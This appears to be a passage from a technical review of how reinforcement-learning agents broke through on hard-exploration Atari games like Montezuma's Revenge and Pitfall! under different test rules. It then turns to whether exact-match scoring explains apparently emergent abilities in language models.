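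Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues got around this with a pseudo-count. They used a density model, a program that estimates how probable a screen is, given all the screens so far. Let ρ be the probability it gives to a screen, and ρ′ the probability it would give to the same screen after seeing it once more. If the model were simply counting, with N̂ sightings out of n̂ screens in total, then ρ would be N̂/n̂ and ρ′ would be (N̂ + 1)/(n̂ + 1). Solving these two equations gives

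N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If one more sighting raises the probability from 2% to 2.97%, the pseudo-count is about 2. If it raises the probability only from 2% to 2.01%, the model has little left to learn about this screen, and the pseudo-count is about 196. The density model works on a shrunken grey picture of 42 by 42 pixels and predicts each pixel from its neighbours, so a new screen that resembles old ones gets a count above zero. The agent then adds this bonus to the game's own reward:

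bonus = 0.05 / √(N̂ + 0.01)

The agent receives a bonus of 0.5 for a completely new screen, about 0.05 for a screen with a pseudo-count of 1, and 0.005 for one with a pseudo-count of 100. It therefore has rewards to learn from long before it reaches the key, and as the bonus for the starting area shrinks, it has a reason to go further.

The first level of Montezuma's Revenge has 24 rooms. After 50 million frames, the agent with the bonus had visited 15 of them, and the same agent without it had visited two. The agent with the bonus averaged 2,461 points after 50 million frames and 3,439 after 100 million. One training run consistently reached 6,600 points.

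People tended to repeat the 6,600 figure, which can distort a best-score curve. Salimans and Chen list it in their comparison of published results, next to 3,705.5 for a successor method from 2017. This makes the successor look much worse, although its score is slightly higher than the earlier method's average of 3,439.

### How much of the rise came from the bonus

The two agents differed only in the bonus, so the bonus caused the gap between 15 rooms and two. The score also depended on a change that Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues had made to DQN's learning rule in both agents, so that it used the total reward the agent went on to collect as well as the agent's own estimates. Without that change, the agent with the bonus still explored much further than the one without it, but its performance soon collapsed.

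Small training rules also affected scores. When the team added the bonus to A3C and the training software treated each lost life as the end of a game, the average score on Montezuma's Revenge was 142.5. When they dropped that rule, the average rose to 1,127.

*Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) suggests that a better learner would not have ended the plateau without an exploration bonus. It tested several exploration methods on Rainbow, a stronger descendant of DQN. Rainbow still did poorly with ε-greedy exploration, but with a pseudo-count bonus it reached 5,000 points within 200 million frames, about as good as with newer bonuses. The bonus raised the agent's score from near zero, and the better learner then gained more from the bonus.

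The bonus also helped on other games. Plain A3C failed to beat random play by 50% on 15 of 60 games, and adding the bonus cut that number to 10. In Freeway, the bonus raised A3C's average score from 0 to 27. It lowered scores in some games where plain exploration already worked well enough. In the platform game H.E.R.O., the average fell from about 32,600 to 15,100.

Sasikumar obtained similar results in Montezuma's Revenge with a bonus that counted features of the screen instead of whole screens. The simple learner that had been stuck at 399.5 now averaged 2,745, visited 14 rooms and had the same peak of 6,600. *Count-Based Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the published version of this work, explains that in Freeway too large a bonus made the chicken stand still, because each new arrangement of traffic earned a reward.

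### Starting points and instructions from people

Two other attempts kept an existing learning method and used human help to make rewards easier to find. Hosu and Rebedea saved 100 positions from a person's play and started each DQN training game from one chosen at random. Some of these positions were close to a reward, so random moves had a fair chance of reaching it. After 50 million frames the agent averaged 379.1 points.

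The score of 379 is not comparable with DQN's zero, because Hosu and Rebedea also started the test games from positions taken from human play, though not the ones used in training. Random play averaged 177.1 in this test, compared with 0.3 from the normal start, so nearly half of the apparent rise from 0 to 379 required no learning. The rest came from learning, but the agent only collected nearby rewards and did not learn to avoid monsters.

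Kaplan and colleagues gave the agent written instructions, such as "Climb down the ladder" and "Jump to the rope". They first trained a network to classify whether a pair of screens matched a sentence, using 15,000 frames from their own play. The agent then worked through a list of instructions in order and received a small extra reward each time the network classified one as complete. After 10 million frames, the agent scored 500 points, compared with 0.0 for DQN and 0.1 for A3C. After 60 million, it scored 3,500.

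Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not like-for-like, because their agent had directions through the rooms and the others had only the screen. They add that the pseudo-count agent, without directions, had got equally deep into the labyrinth after 10 million frames.

The paper's most informative experiment was a preliminary one without language, which rewarded A3C for reaching hand-picked places in the first room. The agent averaged 400 points and consistently got out of the room. A3C could evidently see the ladders and time the jumps well enough, but had lacked a reward along the way.

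### Whether the score hid earlier progress

An agent could get steadily better at the first room and still score zero. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues therefore also tracked the number of rooms visited, which they consider a good measure of ability. They read this number from the console's memory without showing it to the agent. It reflects progress that the average score misses. The agent without the bonus had seen two rooms, and since the only ways out of the first room are locked, it must have fetched the key and opened a door at least once.

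The plateau and the jump also appear in the number of rooms visited. According to Sasikumar, no agent before 2016 had visited more than three rooms without tailoring to the game, and the pseudo-count agent then visited 15. That agent's progress looks much greater in rooms than in points. Fifteen rooms is over 60% of the first level, but its score of 6,600 is less than 1% of what expert players score, which Salimans and Chen put at more than 700,000. (Uber later announced that its Go-Explore method had raised the best score a hundredfold.) Rooms and points also don't always rise together. In *Exploration by Maximizing Rényi Entropy for Reward-Free RL Framework* (2020), a new method visited only slightly more rooms than random network distillation, a later kind of bonus, but earned more points because it reached more of the places where points are earned.

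Counting rooms does not measure progress within the first room, where the early agents were stuck. An agent that had learned to climb down both ladders and jump over the skull, but not to get the key, would still have one room and no points. But there is little reason to think agents made such progress, because nothing in the game rewarded it.

When Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo re-scored arithmetic problems, they gave partial credit for a language model's old answers, which changed the chart but not the model. In an Atari game, the agent also learns from the score, so partial credit during training changes the agent. Kaplan and colleagues gave this kind of partial credit by placing rewards by hand in the first room, which raised A3C's score from 0 to 400 points. The game's scoring kept results near zero mainly by giving the agents nothing to learn from, and much less by hiding what they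 had learned.

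## The Atari jumps and the rules they were scored under, 2018 to 2026

In early 2018, the best programs that learned Montezuma's Revenge without human help averaged under 4,000 points, and on another Atari game, Pitfall!, they scored nothing. By 2021, the best averages were 1.7 million points on Montezuma's Revenge and 102,571 on Pitfall!, where the maximum is about 112,000. New methods produced much of this rise, but the record-setting teams also gave their programs different kinds of help and tested them under different rules. Some of those differences changed the score more than tenfold.

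Pitfall! is a jungle adventure game with 255 screens. The player earns points by collecting treasure and loses them for mistakes such as falling into a hole. Treasures are so rare that a program seldom finds one by chance, and moving around tends to lose points. A program that learns only from the score is therefore likely to learn to do nothing, which scores 0.

### Random network distillation

The pseudo-count bonus of 2016 needed a model of how probable each screen was. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, measured unfamiliarity more simply, with two neural networks. The target network has random weights that never change, and it turns each screen x into a list of numbers f(x). The predictor network learns to reproduce those numbers on the screens that the agent has seen. Its error serves as the exploration bonus:

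bonus = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

Here f̂(x) is the predictor's output. The error is small on familiar screens, which the predictor has trained on many times, and large on new kinds of screens.

Earlier bonuses of this type rewarded errors in predicting what would happen next, so an agent could keep earning them by watching something unpredictable, such as static on a television. The target network's meaningless outputs avoid this problem because they are always the same for the same screen. Burda and colleagues tested the difference by changing only what the predictor had to predict. When it had to predict the next screen's features, the agent averaged 400 points. It ended up stepping back and forth between two rooms because random repeats of its actions made its next room unpredictable.

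Agents trained with random network distillation averaged 8,152, and the best one often found 22 of the first level's 24 rooms. The same learning algorithm, PPO, averaged 2,497 without the bonus. All of these agents trained on 1.97 billion frames, which is about a year of continuous play and ten times what DQN had when it scored zero. PPO's result suggests that a good part of the rise since DQN came from longer training. As Burda and colleagues point out, random play occasionally reaches the first key, and a program that plays for long enough and learns well from rare successes can improve from there.

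The method had trouble with locked doors. The first level has four keys and six doors, any key opens any door, and each key works once. To finish, the agent has to leave two easy doors shut and save two keys for the last two, although opening the easy doors would earn points at once. The agent did this only rarely, and by accident. On Pitfall! it averaged −3 points, and PPO averaged 0.

### Learning from human play

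Salimans and Chen avoided the exploration problem by using a recording of one successful game played by a person. Their program first practised from a saved position near the end of the recording until it scored at least as well as the person did from there. They then moved the starting point back a little and repeated the process until the program could play from the beginning.

If random play had a 1 in 10 chance of passing each of the five obstacles before the key in the first room, reaching the key would take about 100,000 tries. A program that starts just before the last obstacle would need about ten tries to get past it. Once it has learned that, it would need about ten more for each earlier obstacle, working backward, for a total of about 50.

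Yusuf Aytar and colleagues used YouTube videos of people playing instead of a recording from the emulator. According to Burda and colleagues, several such methods matched or beat human experts on Montezuma's Revenge in 2018, scoring far above the 8,152 points that random network distillation reached. These results don't belong on the same curve as that score because a person had already found the route. The games were also deterministic, meaning the same actions always led to the same result, so a program could succeed by memorizing a sequence of moves.

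### Go-Explore

Researchers at Uber announced Go-Explore in 2018 and published the full account, *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues), in 2021. They attribute the failures of earlier bonuses to two problems. The first, detachment, comes from bonuses shrinking with each visit. If an agent explores the left side of a maze for a while and forgets the way to the right side, the bonus that once led it there may already be used up. The second, derailment, comes from adding random moves throughout a game. A distant room may take hundreds of correct actions to reach, and one random move on the way can kill the character.

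Go-Explore deals with both by keeping an archive of the places it has reached. It shrinks each screen to a small, coarse grey picture and treats all screens that give the same picture as one place, or cell. For each cell it stores the best route found so far and a saved state of the emulator. It then repeats these steps:

1. It picks a cell from the archive by lottery. A cell's weight is 1/√(C + 1), where C is how often the program has visited it while exploring, so a new cell has a weight of 1 and a cell with 99 visits has a weight of 0.1.
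2. It returns to the cell by loading the saved state, with no need to play its way there.
3. It explores from there with 100 random actions, each of which repeats the previous one with a probability of 95%, so that the character keeps moving in one direction for a while.
4. It adds any new cells to the archive, and replaces a stored route if it has found one that is shorter or scores more.

The weight has the same form as the classic exploration bonus, 1/√N, but Go-Explore uses it only to choose where to start. A cell stays in the archive no matter how often the program visits it.

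After two billion frames, the result is a list of joystick actions that works only if the game responds in exactly the same way every time. Ecoffet and colleagues call the last phase robustification, and it turns this list into a program that can react to the game. It uses Salimans and Chen's backward method, but replaces the human recording with ten routes from separate Go-Explore runs and adds randomness to the game. On Montezuma's Revenge, the routes scored 24,758 on average and the finished program scored 43,791. Training could improve on the routes because it adjusted the details of play and could draw on the best of the ten.

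### Agent57

DeepMind's Agent57 appeared in 2020 and kept the exploration bonus. Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, built it on an earlier program called Never Give Up (NGU), which multiplies two measures of novelty:

bonus = e × min(max(α, 1), 5)

The first factor, e, is high for screens that the agent has not yet seen in the current game, and it resets with each new game. The second, α, uses random network distillation to measure novelty over all of training. A room that the agent has visited a thousand times therefore still earns a bonus the first time the agent enters it in a new game, and a room it has never seen can earn up to five times as much. This helps keep the bonus for distant areas from running out.

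NGU trains 32 ways of playing within one network. Some mostly pursue the bonus and others mostly the game's points. They also differ in γ, which sets how much distant rewards count. With γ = 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away is worth almost nothing, but with γ = 0.9999 it keeps 90% of its value. NGU gives all 32 equal playing time, although some games need much more exploration than others. Agent57 has a selector that favours those that have recently scored well but occasionally tries the others, similar to the rule that guided the Go programs' searches.

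Agent57 was the first program of its kind to beat the average human score on all 57 games of the standard Atari set. The best earlier programs had done so on 51 or 52 and often learned nothing on the rest.

### The records side by side

| Program | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall! | Sticky actions in the test | Special help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random network distillation | 8,152 | −3 | yes | none |
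| Agent57 | 9,352 | 18,756 | no | none |
| Go-Explore, cells from screens | 43,791 | 6,954 | yes | saved states |
| Go-Explore, cells from positions | 1,731,645 | 102,571 | yes | saved states, position data |
| Go-Explore, learned return | 97,728 | 20,093 | yes | position data |
| Average human | 4,753 | 6,464 | | |

The researchers used position data to define each distinct place, or cell, in Go-Explore by the room, the character's coordinates and, in Montezuma's Revenge, the level and the keys held. Small handwritten programs read this data from the screen. For the version with saved states, the researchers also wrote rules for Montezuma's Revenge that favoured cells with more keys, higher levels and unexplored neighbours.

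Most of the jump in scores came from what the researchers told the program about each game. The famous score of 1.7 million, which depended on this help, is about 150 times the best earlier average under the same test rules, 11,618. The version that used only the screen images scored less than four times that average. On Pitfall!, the program reached 6% of the maximum score without position data and 92% with it. Even 6% was an advance, because no program had scored a point on Pitfall! with sticky actions before.

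### Sticky actions

Under the older test rules, each game began with a random number of idle moves, up to 30, and was deterministic after that. A program could therefore do well by memorizing one sequence of actions for each possible start. In 2018, Marlos Machado and colleagues recommended a stricter rule called sticky actions, under which the emulator has a 25% chance at every step of ignoring the program's choice and repeating the previous action. Human players have a similar problem when they press a button slightly too early or too late, as they often do.

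Sticky actions matter when the action has to change at an exact moment, not while the character is walking in a straight line. If a memorized route has 20 such moments, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. A program has to use what is on the screen to recover from a late jump.

Agent57 played without sticky actions, so its scores are hard to compare with those of programs that used them. Ecoffet and colleagues left it out of their main comparison for this reason and did not count it when they wrote that no earlier program had scored on Pitfall!. On Montezuma's Revenge, Agent57 averaged only about 15% more than random network distillation, which had played under the harder sticky-action rule. The best-score curve for Pitfall! first rises above zero with NGU and Agent57 if all results are included, but with Go-Explore if only sticky-action results are.

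### The objection to saved states

Go-Explore's finished programs passed the sticky-action test, but Go-Explore found its routes in a deterministic game that it could reload at will. Neither a human player nor a robot in a real kitchen can do that. Reloading also lets a program benefit from luck. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to cross a busy road with a footbridge some way off. If the robot can save its progress between one car and the next, it will find a lucky way straight across, but later practice can't make that route safe.

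Their first answer was that most reinforcement learning takes place in simulators, and a modern simulator can save its state. That is a fair answer for robots trained in simulation, but the comparison with other Atari programs is still uneven, because those programs had to play their way back each time. Access to saved states was not enough by itself, though, since the 2012 tree search also had it and failed on Montezuma's Revenge.

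A better version of the program never reloads a saved game. Instead, a neural network learns to travel to any chosen cell by following the stored route one cell at a time, with a small reward for each cell it reaches. Sticky actions are on throughout. The network also helps with exploring, because once it has learned to jump over one skull, it can use that skill elsewhere. Using the network to aim for new cells found about four times as many of them as random actions did. This version averaged 97,728 points on Montezuma's Revenge and 20,093 on Pitfall!, and its scores were still rising when training stopped. Another team independently built a similar program, which scored somewhat lower on both games.

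So the approach does not depend on reloading saved states, although reloading raised the score about eighteenfold on Montezuma's Revenge and fivefold on Pitfall!. But Ecoffet and colleagues tested learned return only with position data. They published no score for Go-Explore with neither saved states nor position data, the version needed for a fair comparison with random network distillation.

A separate experiment supports the idea of returning before exploring. A simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and put it on a particular shelf, and got a reward only for success. Go-Explore with saved states solved this in 99% of runs. PPO with a count-based exploration bonus, using the same definition of cells, never found a reward in two billion frames. It often touched the object but had trouble getting back to the point of grasping it, as expected if derailment was the problem.

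### A score that turned negative

The score counter in Montezuma's Revenge rolls over to zero when it passes a million. The Arcade Learning Environment calculates reward as the change in score, so it treated the rollover as a loss of a million points, the largest penalty in the game. Nobody had noticed because no earlier program had come close to that score. Ecoffet and colleagues patched the software, and their average of 1.7 million would have been impossible without the patch.

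Other games may have had a similar ceiling. The routes that Go-Explore found for Frostbite, Q*bert, Video Pinball and Yars' Revenge each averaged between 999,975 and 999,999 points.

The team found another bug in the same game, which stopped a player on the last life from reaching the next level. The version with learned return had learned to die when that was a quick way back to a room's entrance, since dying doesn't lower the score. As a result, it often finished a level on its last life and got stuck. For that version, the researchers ended every game at the first death.

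Even the score of 1.7 million, where the curve for this game ends, partly reflects a time limit. The standard software stops a game after 400,000 frames, just under two hours of play. Without that limit, one of the trained programs frequently scored over 40 million in games lasting about 58 hours.

### What "human level" meant

Most Atari papers report a human-normalized score, in which random play is 0% and an average human score is 100%. The world record on Montezuma's Revenge is 1.2 million points, about 250 times the average human score of 4,753.

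| Program | Compared with the average human | Compared with the human record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random network distillation | 1.7 times | 0.7% |
| Agent57 | 2.0 times | 0.8% |
| Go-Explore, cells from screens | 9.2 times | 3.6% |
| Go-Explore, cells from positions | 364 times | 144% |

All four programs are superhuman by the usual standard, but only the last one beats the best person. Without position data, Go-Explore beat the average human on Pitfall! by 8%, with a score that was 6% of the maximum. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues acknowledge that the usual baselines may underestimate what people can do, but defend them as a mark of reasonable performance. The baselines seem adequate for what Agent57 showed, that a program no longer fails completely at any of the 57 games, but they are too low a bar for calling the games solved.

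### Whether the gains carried over to other games

Burda and colleagues tested random network distillation on six hard-exploration games. It clearly beat plain PPO on Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Venture, but made little difference on Gravitar and Solaris and none on Pitfall!. In their 2019 benchmarking study, Adrien Ali Taïga and colleagues also tested easier games and found that exploration bonuses could do worse there than ordinary ε-greedy exploration. The rising record on Montezuma's Revenge had therefore made progress in exploration methods look greater than it was.

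Agent57 is the best counterexample, since it handled the easy games as well as the hard ones. But it took 78 billion frames, equivalent to 41 years of continuous play, so its success might have come from the amount of training rather than the method. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022) largely settled the question with MEME, a reworked Agent57 that learns more from each frame. MEME beat the average human on all 57 games within 390 million frames. DQN had scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge after more than half as many frames. MEME did not need decades of play, although it did more computing per frame.

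Kapturowski and colleagues note that the programs with the highest average scores across the 57 Atari games still did poorly on Pitfall! and Montezuma's Revenge. Doing well on these two games required methods aimed at exploration.

Go-Explore's breadth is harder to judge because most of its scores come from deterministic versions of the games. It found routes that outscored the average human in all 55 games the team tried, but the team ran robustification, which takes a lot of computation, on only eleven of them and left the other 44 deterministic. The team chose those eleven because they were hard to explore or because other programs still scored below humans on them.

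### Results with less training

Few university groups have the computing budget to train on billions of frames. In *The Exploration-Exploitation Dilemma Revisited*, Yan, Gan and colleagues (2024) gave each method 50 million steps on Montezuma's Revenge, or 200 million frames at the usual four frames a step. This was about a tenth of what Burda and colleagues had used. Over three runs, PPO averaged 440 points and random network distillation averaged 1,810. The pseudo-count program of 2016 had averaged 3,439 after 100 million frames. This suggests that the 2018 record depended a lot on longer training. It does not show that the older bonus was better, because the learning algorithms differed.

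Yan and colleagues' method, AdaZero, averaged 6,630. It reduces the bonus on screens that a second network rates as familiar to the agent. They also write that random network distillation with this addition matched its originally published score of 8,152 in a tenth of the training, but the score they report for the combination is 6,390.

In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) tested a bonus for learning progress, which rewards the agent when its predictions improve rather than whenever they are wrong. With this bonus, the agent reached a meaningful score on Montezuma's Revenge within 20 million steps, while random network distillation needed 50 million. They also tested NGU, the basis of Agent57, which earned no reward in 50 million steps. DeepMind had released no official code, so they rebuilt NGU from the published description. A mistake in the rebuilding could explain the zero, as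 could the training run, which was very short by DeepMind's standards. Either way, the 2020 record was still out of reach for an ordinary laboratory five years later.

### Language and vision models

GPT-4o scored 0 on Montezuma's Revenge and −158 on Pitfall! in *Exploration with Foundation Models* (Sasso, Conserva and colleagues, 2025). Its input was the last few frames, a list of possible actions and a one-sentence prompt asking which action to take. People find the first key in Montezuma's Revenge quickly because they know what keys and ladders are for. Training on text and images also covers this, so models trained that way might be expected to explore well without any training on the game.

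GPT-4o scored this zero for a different reason than DQN. It correctly worked out that it should fetch the key or jump over the pit, but it repeatedly mistimed its moves. An exploration bonus would not have helped on Montezuma's Revenge, because the model had already identified where to go. It did better on games that don't require precise moves, scoring 21 points on Freeway, where people average about 30.

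Newer models have similar trouble with movement. *AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested models including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 on 20 Atari games, pausing the game while the model thought. When asked about short sequences of frames, the models correctly identified what was on the screen 61% to 100% of the time, but how things were moving only 47% to 74% of the time. Another model reviewed failed turns and seldom attributed them to poor exploration or a misunderstanding of the rules. Programs trained on a single game came first in 14 of the 16 games where Fu and colleagues could include one.

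Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall! are not among the 20 games. Each test lasted 30 seconds, and Fu and colleagues left out games that give too little feedback in that time. They also turned off sticky actions.

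## Whether all-or-nothing scoring creates sudden jumps

An Atari agent learns from its score, so scoring without partial credit can stop it from learning. A language model gets most of its abilities before it is tested, by learning to predict the next token in huge amounts of text, so this kind of scoring can only hide what it has learned. In 2022, researchers at Google and elsewhere collected dozens of tasks on which small language models seemed to have learned nothing and large ones did well. Researchers have since disagreed about how much of that difference comes from the scoring.

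### Emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. On a chart of scores against model size, the line stays flat at the level of random guessing, then rises in a way nobody could have predicted by extending the flat part.

On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and then did much better. Google's LaMDA models needed 68 billion. On MMLU, models with about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while some with 70 to 280 billion clearly did.

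Wei and colleagues thought scoring might partly explain the jumps, since requiring an exact match can hide gradual progress on long answers. On six tasks, they found that even among small models, whose scores hardly changed, models gave the right answer a higher probability as size increased. But they considered this explanation incomplete, because scores also jumped on multiple-choice tasks, where a model only has to pick one option.

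### The arithmetic of exact answers

If an answer has n parts and each is right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability pⁿ. For an answer with 100 parts:

| Chance that each part is right | Chance that all 100 are right | Average number of wrong parts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 0.003% | 10 |
| 95% | 0.6% | 5 |
| 99% | 37% | 1 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 0.1 |

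Reducing the average number of wrong parts from ten to five raises the exact score by less than one point, while reducing it from one to 0.1 raises the score by more than 50 points.

Schaeffer and colleagues built their 2023 argument on this arithmetic. They assumed that a model's loss per token, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the right token, falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows:

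loss = (N/c)^α, with α below zero

p = e^(−loss)

If a model gets each of an answer's n tokens right with independent probability p, its exact-match score is pⁿ. As the model improves, this score stays near zero for a long time and then rises. The expected number of wrong tokens, about n(1 − p), starts to fall much earlier.

The chart can exaggerate the contrast further, because a test with few questions cannot measure very low success rates and there are few large models, with wide gaps in size between them. The GPT-3 family that Schaeffer and colleagues could query had four sizes. The largest was 26 times the size of the second largest, so even a steady improvement between those two would look like a single jump.

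### Tests of the argument

The paper "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" re-scored GPT-3's answers to two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems, and the jump disappeared. A second test on the same tasks is more convincing because it kept the all-or-nothing rule. With many more questions, even the smallest models scored above chance, and accuracy fell with answer length roughly as pⁿ predicts, where p is the chance of getting each token right and n is the number of tokens. Accuracy had been improving with size even among the small models, but it was too low for the original tests to detect.

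"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also surveyed BIG-Bench, whose tasks use 39 different metrics, and found signs of emergence under at most five of them. In a hand-labelled list of emergent abilities, more than 92% appeared under just two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade, which awards a point if the model gives the right option the highest probability. That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how often each metric was used, since a metric applied to most tasks would account for most of the jumps even if it did not cause them.

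Sudden jumps in LaMDA's scores on some multiple-choice tasks disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues replaced all-or-nothing scoring with the Brier score, the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the correct answer.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also describes jumps produced on purpose in image models, where nobody had reported any. In one experiment, networks learned to compress and reconstruct small photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the share of photographs with an error below a chosen cutoff rose abruptly. In another, networks classified handwritten characters, and their accuracy on single characters improved gradually. When a network got credit only for classifying every character in a sequence correctly, the curve resembled a published curve for an emergent ability.

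The image experiments prove that a metric can create a jump, but they do not show that any particular jump arose this way. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge this and do not deny that language models can have emergent abilities.

### Where independence fails

The parts of a real answer are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues admit in a footnote. If all 100 parts follow from one idea, and the model gets that idea right 95% of the time, the whole answer is right 95% of the time, rather than the 0.6% expected if the parts were independent. ARC, which gives credit only for a completely correct grid, is probably closer to this case, because one rule determines all the cells.

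*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) measured how accuracy changes over a long task. In each turn, a model received a word, looked up its number in a list and added that number to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. At a constant accuracy of 99%, a model would have a 50% chance of completing nearly 70 turns without a mistake. The best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns.

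Length itself caused part of the decline, since accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start even when the researchers had filled the history with correct answers. Accuracy fell further when they planted errors in the history. If accuracy falls along the task, an estimate of the exact score based on the first step is too high. But if one mistake leads to more, mistakes cluster in the same answers, and more answers are entirely right than the average accuracy would suggest. Models can also notice and correct a mistake, so a wrong step doesn't always make the final answer wrong. The formula therefore helps explain why exact scores lag behind, but it doesn't reliably predict the size of the gap.

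### Replies to the argument

*Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei's 2023 reply, defended exact match as what users want. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and 37 is of little use even though it is close. This is a good reason to keep the metric, but it doesn't explain what causes the jump. Wei's other points are more relevant to the cause. On a task of converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, the loss itself had a sharp bend. Wei had also seen no substantial evidence that anyone could use smooth measures to predict when an exact score would rise.

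Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models of different sizes on the same collection of text. They compared test scores with training loss, the average loss per token on that text. Models with the same loss had about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight of the twelve tests, scores improved from the start. On the other four (MMLU, a similar exam in Chinese, and a set of mathematics problems in both English and Chinese), scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2.

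Du and colleagues then re-scored the two exams with continuous metrics. The probability the models gave to the correct option also began to rise only at the threshold. The Brier score, where lower is better, had improved earlier, but this was misleading because a model can lower its score by becoming less confident, without learning any answers. On a four-option question, putting full confidence in a random option gives an average Brier score of 1.5, while spreading the probability evenly gives 0.75. The models reached 0.75 only around the threshold. Falling confidence may also explain some of LaMDA's smooth Brier curves.

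This is good evidence that some floors are not just a product of coarse scoring. It is weaker evidence for sudden jumps, because scores climbed gradually once the loss had passed the threshold. Du and colleagues did not re-score the mathematics problems, which take several steps to solve, so compounding errors could still explain the floor on those problems. The figure of 2.2 applies only to their training text, because losses on different collections of text are not comparable.

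On a multiple-choice test, a model can give the right option more probability and still choose a wrong one, for example if the right option rises from 2% to 4% while a wrong one rises from 3% to 5%. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues examined this in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), using a set of school science questions. For about 90% of the questions, the probability of the right answer among all possible tokens was strongly correlated with training compute. When they counted only the probability shared among the listed options, this was true of only 40%. Switching to the Brier score did not help, which shows that a continuous metric is not always smooth or predictable.

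### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments found jumps that cannot come from errors compounding across tokens. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed small language models through training on tasks with single-token answers, such as continuing a repeated sequence. The probability of the correct token stayed very low, then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next. At the same time, the model learned which earlier tokens to use. When the researchers transferred these attention patterns into the copy saved just before the jump, that copy gained most of the ability.

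Each model size came in ten versions with different random starting values, and the ability appeared at different times in different versions, or not at all. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) had found something similar when they trained 200 versions of small models on addition. At many model sizes, the versions fell into two groups, one that could add numbers longer than any in training and one that could not. The two groups remained when the researchers measured the loss on the worst digit instead of exact matches. As models grew, the average score rose fairly smoothly because more versions succeeded, although a single series of models could jump from one group to the other.

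Zhao and colleagues also partly reset a small Qwen model and retrained it 80 times on news text mixed with 10% MMLU questions. Some versions scored near zero, while others scored at least 25%, the score expected from random guessing. The low-scoring versions had not learned the answer format, so a jump on a multiple-choice test may come from a model learning how to answer rather than learning the subject.

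Two other papers support the case for smooth progress. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that a simple formula accurately relates benchmark accuracy to training compute. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) had models read expert solutions and measured, among other things, how highly they ranked each next token. These measures improved smoothly during training and predicted later accuracy over an 18-fold increase in compute with about half the error of existing methods. This partly supplies the evidence that Wei had found missing.

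The two sets of findings are compatible if a benchmark combines many small skills. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) found that a smooth average loss can hide many separate jumps at different times. Scores on a broad test would then tend to improve smoothly, while scores on a test of one narrow skill could jump.

However, many tasks do not improve smoothly. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found steady, predictable improvement on only 18. The other 28 included sudden rises but also declines, noise and no trend, so they do not show that jumps are common. A sudden rise can also be predictable. *The Kinetics of Training* (2026) predicted when an ability would abruptly appear in six models that were not used to fit the formula, with a median error of 5%.

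### From model size to calendar time

All of this evidence concerns model size, training compute, loss or the course of a single training run. Applying the argument to a best-score curve requires assuming that the scale of the best models grows by a constant factor each year and that training methods, data and ways of using the models stay the same.

Under those assumptions, Schaeffer and colleagues' formula makes the loss per part shrink by a constant factor each year. Suppose it halves every year, starting from 0.1. An answer with 100 parts then gives this curve:

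| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each part right | 90.5% | 95.1% | 97.5% | 98.8% | 99.4% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| Whole answer right | 0.005% | 0.7% | 8% | 29% | 54% | 73% | 86% |

The score rises from 1% to 10% in one year, then takes about four and a half years to reach 90%, never gaining more than about 25 points in a year. In this model, longer answers delay the climb but do not make it steeper. The share of correct parts follows exactly the same curve 6.6 years earlier, because halving the loss 6.6 times cancels a hundredfold increase in length.

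Sinha and colleagues apply the same arithmetic to METR's time horizon. If a model completes each step correctly with probability p and has a 50% chance of completing a task of H steps, then H = ln 0.5 / ln p, so doubling the horizon requires roughly halving the error rate per step. At METR's doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023, success on a task of fixed length would rise from 1% to 10% in a little over four months and from 10% to 90% in about 19 months.

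Neither assumption holds very well. Laboratories release large models at irregular intervals, so scale grows in steps, and a best-score curve can rise steeply on the day of a release. Methods also change. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which the 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance but older models with 137 and 175 billion parameters did not. Du and colleagues note that LLaMA-13B beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU with less training compute.

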